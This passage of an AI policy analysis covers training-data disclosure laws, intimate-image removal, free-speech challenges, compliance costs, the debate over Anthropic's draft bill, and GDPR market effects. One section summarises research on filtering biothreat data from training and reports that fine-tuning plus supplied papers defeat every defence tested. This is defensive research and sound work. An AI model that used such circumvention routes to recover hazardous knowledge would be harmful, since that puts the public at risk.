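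Both laws give only limited help to an illustrator who wants to know whether a model was trained on one of her drawings. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that an AB 2013 summary may give her a source and a collection period to look into, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. OpenAI's summary groups its data into broad sources, such as public material, partnerships and users. A rule that requires more detail is more useful to her, but competitors may also learn more from it about what data to collect.

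AB 2013 has no minimum company size and no general exemption for open-weight models. It also covers anyone whose retraining or fine-tuning materially changes how a system works or performs. A small firm that fine-tunes a model for the public may therefore have to provide a summary under California law, though it would not have a developer's duties under the EU's one-third test. The statute sets no penalty of its own. According to a legislative analysis, the state was expected to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

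Checking a summary of training data is difficult even with a court's help. In a copyright case in September 2026, Meta disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge found it "rather fanciful" that the company had used only nine. Members of the public, unlike the plaintiffs in that case, cannot question a developer directly, so a drafter who wants accurate summaries should let the regulator compare them with the developer's records.

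The Take It Down Act does not require anyone to inspect a model, because it applies regardless of which model, if any, made the image. A valid removal request must identify the image, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and include a signature and contact details. The platform must then remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies.

However, the act gives platforms more reason to remove an image than to leave it up. A platform risks a penalty from the Federal Trade Commission if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the act protects it from liability if it removes a lawful image in good faith. The act also gives the person who posted the image no formal way to object. US copyright law, which has a similar removal procedure, lets the poster send a counter-notice and makes people who knowingly send false notices liable for damages. Adding these protections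 would reduce wrongful removals, but a counter-notice that restored the image automatically would hurt genuine victims, so penalties for knowingly false requests seem safer.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

A stronger training-data control would require developers to delete dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested whether this works for biology. Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. Training each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the standard approximation, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

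To build the filter, the team had a larger language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. Any training document with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier trained on labelled examples to distinguish hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. More than 90% of documents never reached the classifier, so it added about 0.83% to the compute used for training. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips.

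The strictest filter skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the keywords caught. It removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from a shorter final stage. A milder version used the classifier in the final stage and removed 4.96% of the documents there. The models trained on some of the remaining text twice, so the total number of training tokens was the same for all of them.

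The team measured hazardous knowledge with fairly harmless stand-in questions about subjects such as virology and gene editing. The original multiple-choice test was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the team scored each answer separately so that the model could not compare them, and the filtered models did about as well as chance. Outside biology, the team saw no clear loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading.

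The more important result for open-weight models is that the filtering was hard to undo. The team trained the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats, which took 17 hours on two H200 chips, but the models gained little of the missing knowledge. They withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by existing methods, which try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. The suppression method tested alongside the filter failed quickly even when the team retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, but that retraining did not change the filtered models.

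A determined attacker could train for longer. At $3 per chip-hour, the team's 34 chip-hours would cost about $100. O'Brien and colleagues point out that good data may be harder to get than chips. The stand-in documents and tests, which also cover other fields, cost more than $200,000 to make, and making dangerous ones would require rarer expertise.

The filter fails when someone supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstracts. A user could do the same by uploading a paper or connecting the model to a search engine. A second safeguard, circuit breaking, blocked these answers by disrupting the model's internal processing of hazardous topics. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined extra training with supplied text.

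O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search engine could read the paper without a model, so the model adds little. This is reassuring about a weak model, but less so about one that can explain the paper and correct a novice's mistakes.

Filtering training data may also work only for removing factual knowledge. Other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a filter can remove precise knowledge because it comes from a small share of documents, while tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime don't depend on such knowledge. If they are right, China's limits on insulting or discriminatory training text will have less lasting effect than its tests of output, and filtering should be reserved for hazardous knowledge.

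The experiment supports a filtering duty for some models, but not yet a general one. The models were small, handled only text and answered multiple-choice questions. A much more capable model might work out what the filter had removed, which Gupta and colleagues call derivation. The strict filter also deleted about one document in twelve, most of them presumably harmless. A statute could require a developer to filter for specified hazards, report the share of documents removed, and test the finished model on both hazardous and ordinary biology. The developer would then have a reason to use the more precise classifier. Trusted scientists using a closed model could still get access to the removed papers through a separate database, as the team suggests.

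### Lost labels and open weights

A label helps viewers only if it stays with the content. Metadata can disappear when a platform compresses a video or a user takes a screenshot, and copied text usually carries none. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with standard metadata to eight social platforms, and only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real. A rule that requires AI generators to mark their output therefore also needs to require platforms to preserve and display the mark, as China's rules do. Even then, an unlabeled video may be AI-generated, and viewers who get used to labels may assume it is real.

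Open-weight models escape many of these duties. Someone who runs an image generator on a home computer can often delete the code that adds the label, or retrain the model to remove a mark built into its weights. China's standard applies to organisations that provide a service to the public, and it requires models installed on devices to check their output against keyword lists, keep safety logs and accept updates. A phone maker can comply with these requirements, but they would not affect someone who downloads only the weights and runs them with other software.

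Duties on training data and platforms work better after an open release than labels and filters that run alongside the model. Filtering the training data changes the model itself, so it affects every copy, and a developer can publish a data summary whether or not it publishes the weights. A platform can remove an intimate image without knowing how it was made. For harms that open-weight models can cause, a drafter should therefore apply the duty before training or when content is published, and expect little from labels and filters on the model.

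### Free speech in US courts

In the United States, a court can strike down a content rule even if the rule works. A court reviewing an ordinary economic regulation usually asks only whether the government had a rational basis for it. Most compute rules fall into this category, because selling a chip or performing 10^26 operations conveys no message in itself. But a law that restricts or compels speech has to satisfy the First Amendment. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three levels of review for laws that compel speech.

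| Level of review | What it covers | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Most rules based on the content of speech | A compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Commercial speech | A substantial interest, which the law directly advances without going further than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review, named after a 1985 case | Factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | A reasonable connection to a substantial interest, without undue burden |

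California's election-deepfake law failed strict scrutiny. Judge John Mendez blocked most of it in October 2024, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Eric Goldman's blog, *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law AB 2839 Because It's Unconstitutional Censorship*, 2024). He struck it down in August 2025, finding that it discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge strikes down California deepfake law as unconstitutional* (2025). He also thought California should have relied on fact-checking and replies from other speakers before turning to censorship.

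AB 2839 allowed satire that carried a disclaimer, but that did not save the law in court. The judge found that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke", and Kohls's lawyers said the required text was too large to fit on his videos. Requiring a label is often milder than a ban, but it still compels speech.

Earlier that month, Judge Mendez had ruled against a companion law, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election (*Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, Bloomberg Law, 2025). The ruling relied on Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Congress can override Section 230 but a state cannot, which is one reason a removal duty is safer in a federal law such as the Take It Down Act. California appealed in September 2025, and by March 2026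 both sides had filed briefs, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

The challenge to AB 2013 is a closer case, because the law only requires companies to disclose facts. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that the state is compelling it to speak and to give up trade secrets, and that the statute is too vague. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He reasoned that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. On vagueness, he noted that xAI objected to the law's lack of a definition for "dataset" but used the word without difficulty throughout its own complaint.

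The judge still gave California a weaker victory than it might have expected. He applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the easier *Zauderer* test, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. He left open whether the summaries help consumers and whether the law demands more than it needs.

xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, heard the case on November 18, 2026. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports California on this point. It argues that accurate information about a product helps people to make informed decisions, and that courts should therefore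 review laws requiring it more leniently.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that the decision could also affect compute rules. SB 53 has a compute threshold, but it also compels speech by making developers publish safety frameworks and risk assessments. These may be easier to challenge than AB 2013's summaries because they require judgements about risk. The Ninth Circuit has blocked a California law that made online businesses report on risks to children, partly because it required them to "opine on" harmful content. A law with a compute threshold is therefore protected from a First Amendment challenge only if it requires something other than public speech, such as securing a model against theft.

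A Ninth Circuit ruling on climate disclosure suggests which disclosures the court may let states require. In November 2026 it let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reporting on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk (Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*). At the hearing in January, the judges had focused on First Amendment questions, according to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights*. Emissions from a company's own operations are fairly easy to measure, while estimating financial risk from climate change requires predictions and opinions.

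Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgements, to connect each disclosure to the product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. Requiring a summary of data sources, sizes and dates fits this advice well. Requiring companies to assess whether those data are biased would be much harder to defend, though the answer might matter more to the people the system affects.

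## Estimating compliance cost for large and small firms

A large company can easily afford a duty that would ruin a small one. To compare the cost of two rules, a drafter therefore has to know what each duty costs, which firms owe it, and how much money those firms have.

### Listing the duties and dividing by size

The estimate starts with a list of everything a company must do under the rule. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes a fairly full set of duties for large developers, which can serve as an example of a demanding compute rule. The table adds some content duties from the laws already described.

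| Duty | What makes the cost grow |
|---|---|
| Safety framework, certified every year | Very little. It is nearly fixed for each company |
| Risk report every six months | The number of models, slightly |
| Tests and a system card (a public report on a model) | Each release of a more capable model |
| Review by an independent evaluator | Each review, and how deep it goes |
| Security programme and penetration tests | The amount of equipment and staff, above a high minimum |
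| Incident report within 15 days | Each incident |
| Public summary of training data | Each model, and the number of data sources |
| Removal of intimate images | The number of requests, so roughly the number of users |
| Data licences | The amount of data, whatever the firm's revenue |

The estimate should exclude work that a company would do anyway. Anthropic wrote, when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, that the requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier developers already followed. The law adds little cost for those companies. A newcomer that has never published a system card pays the full cost of compliance, so established developers have an advantage that can't be seen in an industry average.

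The drafter then counts the firms that the rule covers and divides each firm's compliance cost by its size. Revenue is the natural measure of size for a company with customers. The training budget works better for a laboratory with no sales, but it exaggerates the burden. The final training run is only part of the cost of development, as it was for DeepSeek's V3.

A rule that costs less per firm can cost more in total if it covers more firms. A compute rule that costs 20 developers $1 million each comes to $20 million. A content rule that costs 5,000 firms $10,000 each comes to $50 million, even though the cost would be a small burden for most of those firms.

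### A worked example

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's peak, and rents for $2 an hour. The cost of a training run is then

cost = training compute ÷ (operations per second × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. A run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated costs half as large because they assumed cheaper computing.

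If a duty costs $1 million regardless of the size of the model or the company, it adds about 7% to the compute budget of the smaller run and 0.7% to that of the larger one. A content rule that imposes the same duty on every firm offering a generative model would also apply to a firm with $2 million in revenue, which would have to spend half of that revenue on compliance.

The shares change with the price of computing. Renting an H100 cost $4 an hour or more in 2023 and around $2 in 2025. The last row of the table assumes a newer chip, Nvidia's B200, running at 40% of its peak speed.

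| Price per chip-hour | Useful operations per second | Cost of a 10^25 run | $1 million as a share | Cost of a 10^26 run | $1 million as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 4 × 10^14 | $6.9 million | 14% | $69 million | 1.4% |
| $2 | 4 × 10^14 | $14 million | 7% | $139 million | 0.7% |
| $4 | 4 × 10^14 | $28 million | 3.6% | $278 million | 0.4% |
| $4 | 9 × 10^14 | $12 million | 8% | $123 million | 0.8% |

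As computing gets cheaper, a fixed compliance cost becomes a larger share of the training budget. The choice of denominator matters about as much as the price of computing. If the final training run accounts for a third of a company's development spending, a compliance cost equal to 7% of the run is only about 2.4% of that spending.

The $1 million compliance cost is the weakest assumption in the example. It is plausible for outside testing and tighter security, but far too high for a training-data summary. If a small firm needs 100 hours at $100 an hour to write the summary that California's AB 2013 requires, it spends $10,000, or 0.5% of $2 million in revenue. The firm in the example loses half its revenue because the rule imposes an expensive duty and has no minimum company size. A compute rule with a low threshold and no revenue test could burden small firms in a similar way.

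### Forecasts and measured costs

Most published estimates of compliance cost are forecasts made before anyone had to comply, and their sponsors often have an interest in the result. The best-known example is the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act. It covered high-risk uses such as hiring rather than content or compute rules, but its method and the dispute over it are relevant to both kinds of rule.

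The Commission paid for a supporting study by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two consultancies. The researchers estimated how long each task would take, multiplied the time by an average wage, and put the cost of compliance at about €29,000 for an AI system that cost €170,000 to build, or 17% of the development cost. The Commission then allowed for work that companies would do anyway and put the added cost at €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance.

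The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, used the same study to predict a cost of €31 billion over five years. It calculated that a business with €10 million in turnover could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40% of its profit. Most of the €400,000 would go on setting up a quality management system, at a cost the study estimated at €193,000 to €330,000. CEPS replied that the 17% figure applied to a company starting from nothing, and that only a small share of AI systems would count as high-risk.

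Both sides used the same hours and wages but disagreed about the baseline. The Commission's figure is more reasonable for a medical device maker, which already has a quality system, and the critics' for a startup that has never sold a regulated product. Neither figure measures what companies later paid.

Fiscal analyses of US state bills usually cover costs to the state but not to companies. However, state law required California's privacy agency to estimate the economic effect of its rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. In 2024 the agency forecast about $3.5 billion in direct first-year costs across about 52,000 businesses. It put the initial cost at up to about $93,000 for a small business and $123,000 for a typical one. The small difference suggests that most of the cost is fixed. The agency cut its first-year estimate to about $1.2 billion after narrowing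 the rules in 2025, so a regulator can reduce business costs substantially by removing duties from a draft.

In 2025, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, asked three chatbots how many hours a company developing large general-purpose models would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act as the legislature had passed it. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At $150 an hour, the first year would cost $160,000 to $420,000, or at most 0.3% of the compute budget for a training run of 10^26 operations. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, and staff hours leave out the computing and specialists that serious tests require. But even ten times the highest estimate would be only 3% of that budget.

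The time spent on testing and checking in China's filing process burdens small providers more than the paperwork does. The 2025 standard sets the same minimum samples for a startup as for Alibaba. A provider of a text-only service has to write at least 3,000 test questions and check at least 6,600 documents, answers and records by hand. At five minutes for each question and two minutes for each check, that takes about 470 hours, or $14,000 at $30 an hour.

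Waiting for approval can cost much more than the manual checks. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that one company in Hangzhou failed its first review without a clear explanation and took months to pass. A startup that spends $200,000 a month on staff and servers would lose $600,000 in a three-month wait, more than forty times the cost of the manual checks. Still, the regulator had registered 346 generative AI services by the end of March 2025.

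Compliance costs have been measured mainly for technical tasks. The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built for their small models took about 2,900 chip-hours to run, or $5,800 at $2 an hour. If the work grows in proportion to the amount of text, filtering a training set the size of Apertus's would cost about $157,000. Because this cost depends on the size of the dataset, a duty to filter would burden small models less than large ones, unlike a duty to hire an auditor. A small developer would still need somebody to build the filter, unless a public body supplied one.

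### The price of training data

The largest known payment over training data is the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors whose books Anthropic had downloaded from pirate libraries. In September 2025 the company agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works, or roughly $3,100 per work before lawyers' fees. The settlement covered only past conduct and gave Anthropic no licence for future training.

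The $3,100 per work therefore reflects what Anthropic paid for piracy, and is a poor guide to what a licence would cost. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on the books was fair use, which US copyright law allows without payment, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, scanning them and training on the scans. US law sets damages at $750 or more per work in most cases, and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. Anthropic paid about four times the usual minimum and avoided a trial that could have bankrupted it.

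The cost of a training-data control depends mostly on what the law requires a developer to buy. Suppose a developer wants the same 482,000 books. If it may buy and scan used copies at $15 each, it spends about $7 million, half the compute cost of a 10^25 run. If it must license each book at $5,000, it spends $2.4 billion, more than 170 times that compute cost. HarperCollins agreed to the $5,000 price with a technology company in 2024 for three years' use of some of its titles.

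Anthropic could afford the settlement. Its annualized revenue was more than $5 billion in August 2025, so the payment was less than a third of a year's revenue, and it raised $13 billion from investors around the same time. A firm with $2 million in annual revenue that had to pay the same amount per book for 1,000 pirated books would owe $3.1 million, more than a year and a half's revenue.

A licence market can cost a small developer more relative to its sales, even if everyone obeys the law. The amount of text a model needs depends on the model, not on the developer's sales. Negotiating each contract also adds legal fees. At $10,000 per contract, 100 contracts would add $1 million for a developer of any size.

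Large companies can also obtain content in ways that small ones cannot. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's 2024 agreement with News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's technology. A publisher may not bother to negotiate with a startup. Google and Meta can also draw on material that their users post.

A small developer can avoid some of these costs by using text that needs no licence. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on the Common Pile, a 2025 collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of that size. But those Llama models were two years old by then, and such text includes few recent books and little recent news. A legislature that wants developers to pay for training data could create a collective licence with a fee proportional to revenue, like many music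 licences. Small firms would pay less than large ones, but authors might get very little from a company that trains a valuable model before it sells anything.

### The dispute over the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's draft bill

A public argument over who bears the cost of a compute rule began in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day, 24/7 Wall St. reports, David Sacks objected that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" because it treated models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models, though he thought some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. In late November, according to EconoTimes, he added that companies with more resources could absorb the costs more easily than small firms and independent developers.

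More broadly, Sacks objects to testing models before release, which he calls a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. But an industry can thrive while its smallest firms struggle, so this reply does not answer the argument about startups.

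Sacks would have a good case if compute were the only threshold. A well-funded startup can pay for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which costs about $14 million on the assumptions above, and a duty costing $1 million would be a real burden on that startup. But Anthropic's June framework covers only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* describes the combined test as capturing only a small number of developers.

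The table applies both conditions to four invented companies.

| Company | Model above 10^25 FLOP? | Large enough? | Effect of a $1 million duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with $20 million in AI revenue | Yes | No | None. Under a compute threshold alone, 5% of revenue |
| New laboratory with no revenue and $1.2 billion in research spending | Yes | Yes | 0.08% of research spending |
| Developer with $540 million in AI revenue | Yes | Yes | 0.19% of revenue |
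| Software company with $600 million in AI revenue that fine-tunes an open-weight model | Open to dispute | Yes | 0.17% of revenue if covered |

Sacks's "eventually" is right in the sense that a startup with $20 million in revenue that triples every year would reach $540 million in three years and come under the rules. By then, the duty would cost less than 0.2% of its revenue. Even if all the framework's duties together cost $20 million a year, that would be at most 4% of revenue for a company that had just crossed the $500 million threshold.

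This reply holds for the framework, but the draft bill is a separate document. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft translates the framework's ideas into legislative language but "doesn't include everything" the company wants (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) examines the draft's rules on evaluators, state laws and the blocking of models, but doesn't mention a size condition. The dispute depends on how the bill defines a covered developer. Sacks is wrong about small startups if a developer must meet both the compute threshold and the size test, but he is largely right if the bill uses compute alone or lets a regulator waive the size test.

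The fourth company in the table shows where Sacks may have a point even against the framework, which covers companies that "develop" models requiring more than 10^25 FLOP. A software company that adapts a large open-weight model could count as developing it unless the bill has something like the EU's one-third test. The framework also refers to "AI-derived revenue", while Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* refers to "AI-related" revenue, which sounds broader. If a company adds an AI assistant to an accounting program, its AI revenue might include only what customers pay for the assistant on a narrow reading, or all sales of the program on a broad one. Many established software firms could pass $500 million on the broad reading. These firms are not startups, but if they were covered, "most of Silicon Valley" would be less of an exaggeration.

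California used a size condition to reduce opposition to SB 53. According to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee, legislators raised the bill's revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have started in 2030. With the higher threshold, a requirement that costs $1 million to meet takes at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue, down from 1%. Amodei says the $500 million thresholds in SB 53 and RAISE protect smaller laboratories, but Lawfare notes that startups dispute his account. A startup that builds its product on a covered developer's model could pay for that developer's compliance through higher prices.

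The cost of outside evaluation will depend on how much the law demands of evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the leaked draft would let a laboratory pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators could also certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Hashim quotes, expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. That would keep compliance cheap but make the audits nearly worthless. Anthropic's framework suggests licensing evaluators and paying them from a common industry fund. If developers paid into the fund in proportion to revenue, an audit would no longer be a fixed cost, and a company just above the size threshold could get as thorough a review as the largest laboratory.

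The draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so a developer could prepare one set of reports for the whole country. The savings would be modest where state laws are already similar, as in California and New York, because a company can reuse most of the work. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite this part. Cimino says the new wording will make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators, which could bring back some of the duplicated cost.

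## Predicting the effect on competition and innovation

A rule that every firm can afford may still change who competes and what they build. Companies respond by switching suppliers, staying just under a threshold or dropping a product, and a list of compliance costs omits these responses.

### How each kind of rule changes a market

A training-data control raises the price of other people's data, which makes a company's own data, such as its users' posts, more valuable. If the control applies only to new collection, it may also favour companies that collected data earlier, because they keep models that a newcomer cannot legally reproduce.

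Output controls also affect customers' choice of supplier. A hospital that might be fined for what a chatbot tells patients has a reason to pick a well-known developer with a large legal department, even if a smaller developer's model is better.

Some content rules may remove competition that was already limiting the harm. Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can reduce harmful content, bias and misinformation. Zhang considers content bans, operating licences and compulsory curation of training data unnecessary and says they can hurt competition, while well-designed transparency rules and audits help it. Zhang accepts that privacy and copyright may need direct regulation. The paper makes a legal argument and doesn't measure any market. Its argument holds only where users can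 notice a bad answer and switch, so it doesn't cover harm to people who aren't the users, such as victims of sexual deepfakes.

Compute thresholds exempt most small firms but give growing ones a reason to stay just below them. In France, where many labour regulations start to apply at 50 employees, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found in 2016 that firms cluster just under that number.

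A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be for AI. Suppose each doubling of compute is worth the same amount to a developer, and that without the rule it would choose a run larger than the threshold by a fraction x. If it stops at the threshold instead, it loses

K × [(1 + x) × ln(1 + x) − x]

where K is the cost of a run at the threshold. The developer stops if this loss is smaller than the cost of the duties. At 10^26 FLOP, K is about $139 million on the assumptions used earlier. Duties costing $1 million would then hold back developers that wanted up to 12% more compute than the threshold, and duties costing $20 million would hold back those that wanted up to 58% more. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, it outgrows even the second range in about four months. At 10^25 FLOP, where a run costs only $14 million, the same $20 million would deter developers that wanted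 up to three times the threshold. A low threshold with expensive duties could therefore discourage growth for most of a year, unless a revenue test exempts the developer.

Access controls favour companies that already own chips, because a licence requirement usually applies to new purchases. They can also favour one country's suppliers. For example, the November 2026 chip rule exempts companies with US headquarters, which gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones in Malaysia and Brazil. A rival that cannot buy enough chips may learn to train models more efficiently, as DeepSeek did, or buy from chip makers in its own country.

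### Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on how a data rule changes markets comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which took effect on May 25, 2018. It lets people see, correct and erase the data that companies hold about them, and requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using that data. Fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue or €20 million, whichever is higher.

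The GDPR is only an analogy for a rule on AI training data. It covers personal data, while disputes about training data often concern copyrighted or dangerous text. It also applies to restaurants and manufacturers, most of which used data to run their businesses and did not train models. Many of the websites and apps in the studies below earned their money from targeted advertising, and AI developers have depended on it much less.

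In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside vendors that websites use for services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times, from just before the GDPR took effect to December 2018. Their software appeared to each site as a visitor in France and recorded which vendors' domains the browser contacted.

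A week after the law took effect, the average website had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones. The study measured the effect on market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which squares each firm's percentage market share and adds the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market split evenly between two firms scores 5,000.

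| Type of vendor | Index before the GDPR | One week after | Change from before the GDPR to the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | 171 | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for the rise in concentration. Without them, the index for all vendors would have fallen by 6%. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Concentration rose by about 25 points whether or not sites used consent tools, so the websites' own choices seem to explain the rise better than users' consent decisions do.

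The drop is fairly convincing evidence, because about three-quarters of it came within days of the deadline. The recovery is harder to interpret. Johnson and colleagues had no control group, because the law also covers foreign sites that target Europeans. Websites had also been adding vendors before the law took effect. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have brought vendors back once they saw nobody was being fined. Advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, was still more concentrated at the end of the year. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in *Management Science*, kept the main estimates of 15% and 17%. In a separate study using data from the viewpoint of American visitors, Peukert and colleagues also found that concentration rose and that Google played a dominant part.

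An AI content rule would probably have a similar effect on businesses that buy models. If a bank becomes liable for its suppliers' training data, it may drop the supplier it knows least about, even if that supplier broke no rule. A public register of compliant suppliers could reduce this effect by letting small developers show that they are safe to buy from.

### Apps that nobody launched

Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47%. Using a model of how consumers choose apps and developers decide to launch them, the researchers estimated that the drop in new apps would eventually cut consumer surplus, the value people get from a product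 beyond what they pay for it, by 32%.

Most of the estimated harm comes from apps that developers never launched. A developer who removes an existing app already knows that few people use it, so consumers lose little, but the developer of a new app has to guess whether people will use it. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new apps would become hits, and a law cuts launches to 500. If developers could predict success perfectly, they would drop only failures and consumers would still get all 10 hits. If developers couldn't predict success at all, consumers would get about 5. In the Play Store, the number of new apps that reached 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much as the total number of new apps, which is close to what we would expect if developers couldn't predict success.

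*The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, a reply to the study, argues that the study lacks a control group and doesn't account for Google's own cleanup of its store. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it removed outdated ones during 2018. The store lost more than 116,000 apps on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had been removing old apps from its store all along, and the total number of apps there did not fall comparably. Europe also produced less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law drove out a third of all apps.

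These objections seriously weaken the figure for apps that disappeared. The figure for new apps is more reliable, because entry also fell by about half on Apple's store, where Google's policy did not apply. But entry had started to fall in the second half of 2017. Janßen and colleagues think this was because developers saw the law coming, but it may also be because both stores were already full. In their survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law and one in eleven had decided not to launch one. The law clearly stopped some apps, but 47% is probably an upper limit on its effect on entry. The estimated loss to consumers depends on that figure, and it leaves out any value people place on privacy that does not affect which apps they use.

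### Whether firms can replace data with computing

If firms could easily replace data with computing, a rule on data would increase their demand for chips. If they need the two together, the rule also limits how much computing they use.

*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) tested this with records from a large cloud company. It compared about 16,000 firms that used only European data centres with about 16,000 similar firms that used only American ones. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than if they had followed the American trend. They also used 15% less computing, although the law barely regulates computing. Their computing would probably not have fallen so much if they had only deleted files they never used.

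The researchers then estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is how much the ratio of computing to data rises, in percent, when data becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing. At 0 the ratio never changes, and the higher the number, the more easily firms can replace one with the other. They used price differences between data centres to estimate it:

| Industry | Elasticity of substitution | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in total production cost |
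|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.44 | 28% | 0.62% |
| Services | 0.41 | 20% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 0.32 | 15% | 0.08% |

At an elasticity of 0.4, a 22% rise in the cost of data, the average in the study, raises the ratio of computing to data by only about 8%. Firms therefore responded mostly by using less of both. Total costs rose very little because firms spend much less on storing data than on computing, and little on either compared with wages and equipment. The cost of data rose more for small firms, by about 29% for the smallest fifth compared with about 14% for the largest fifth.

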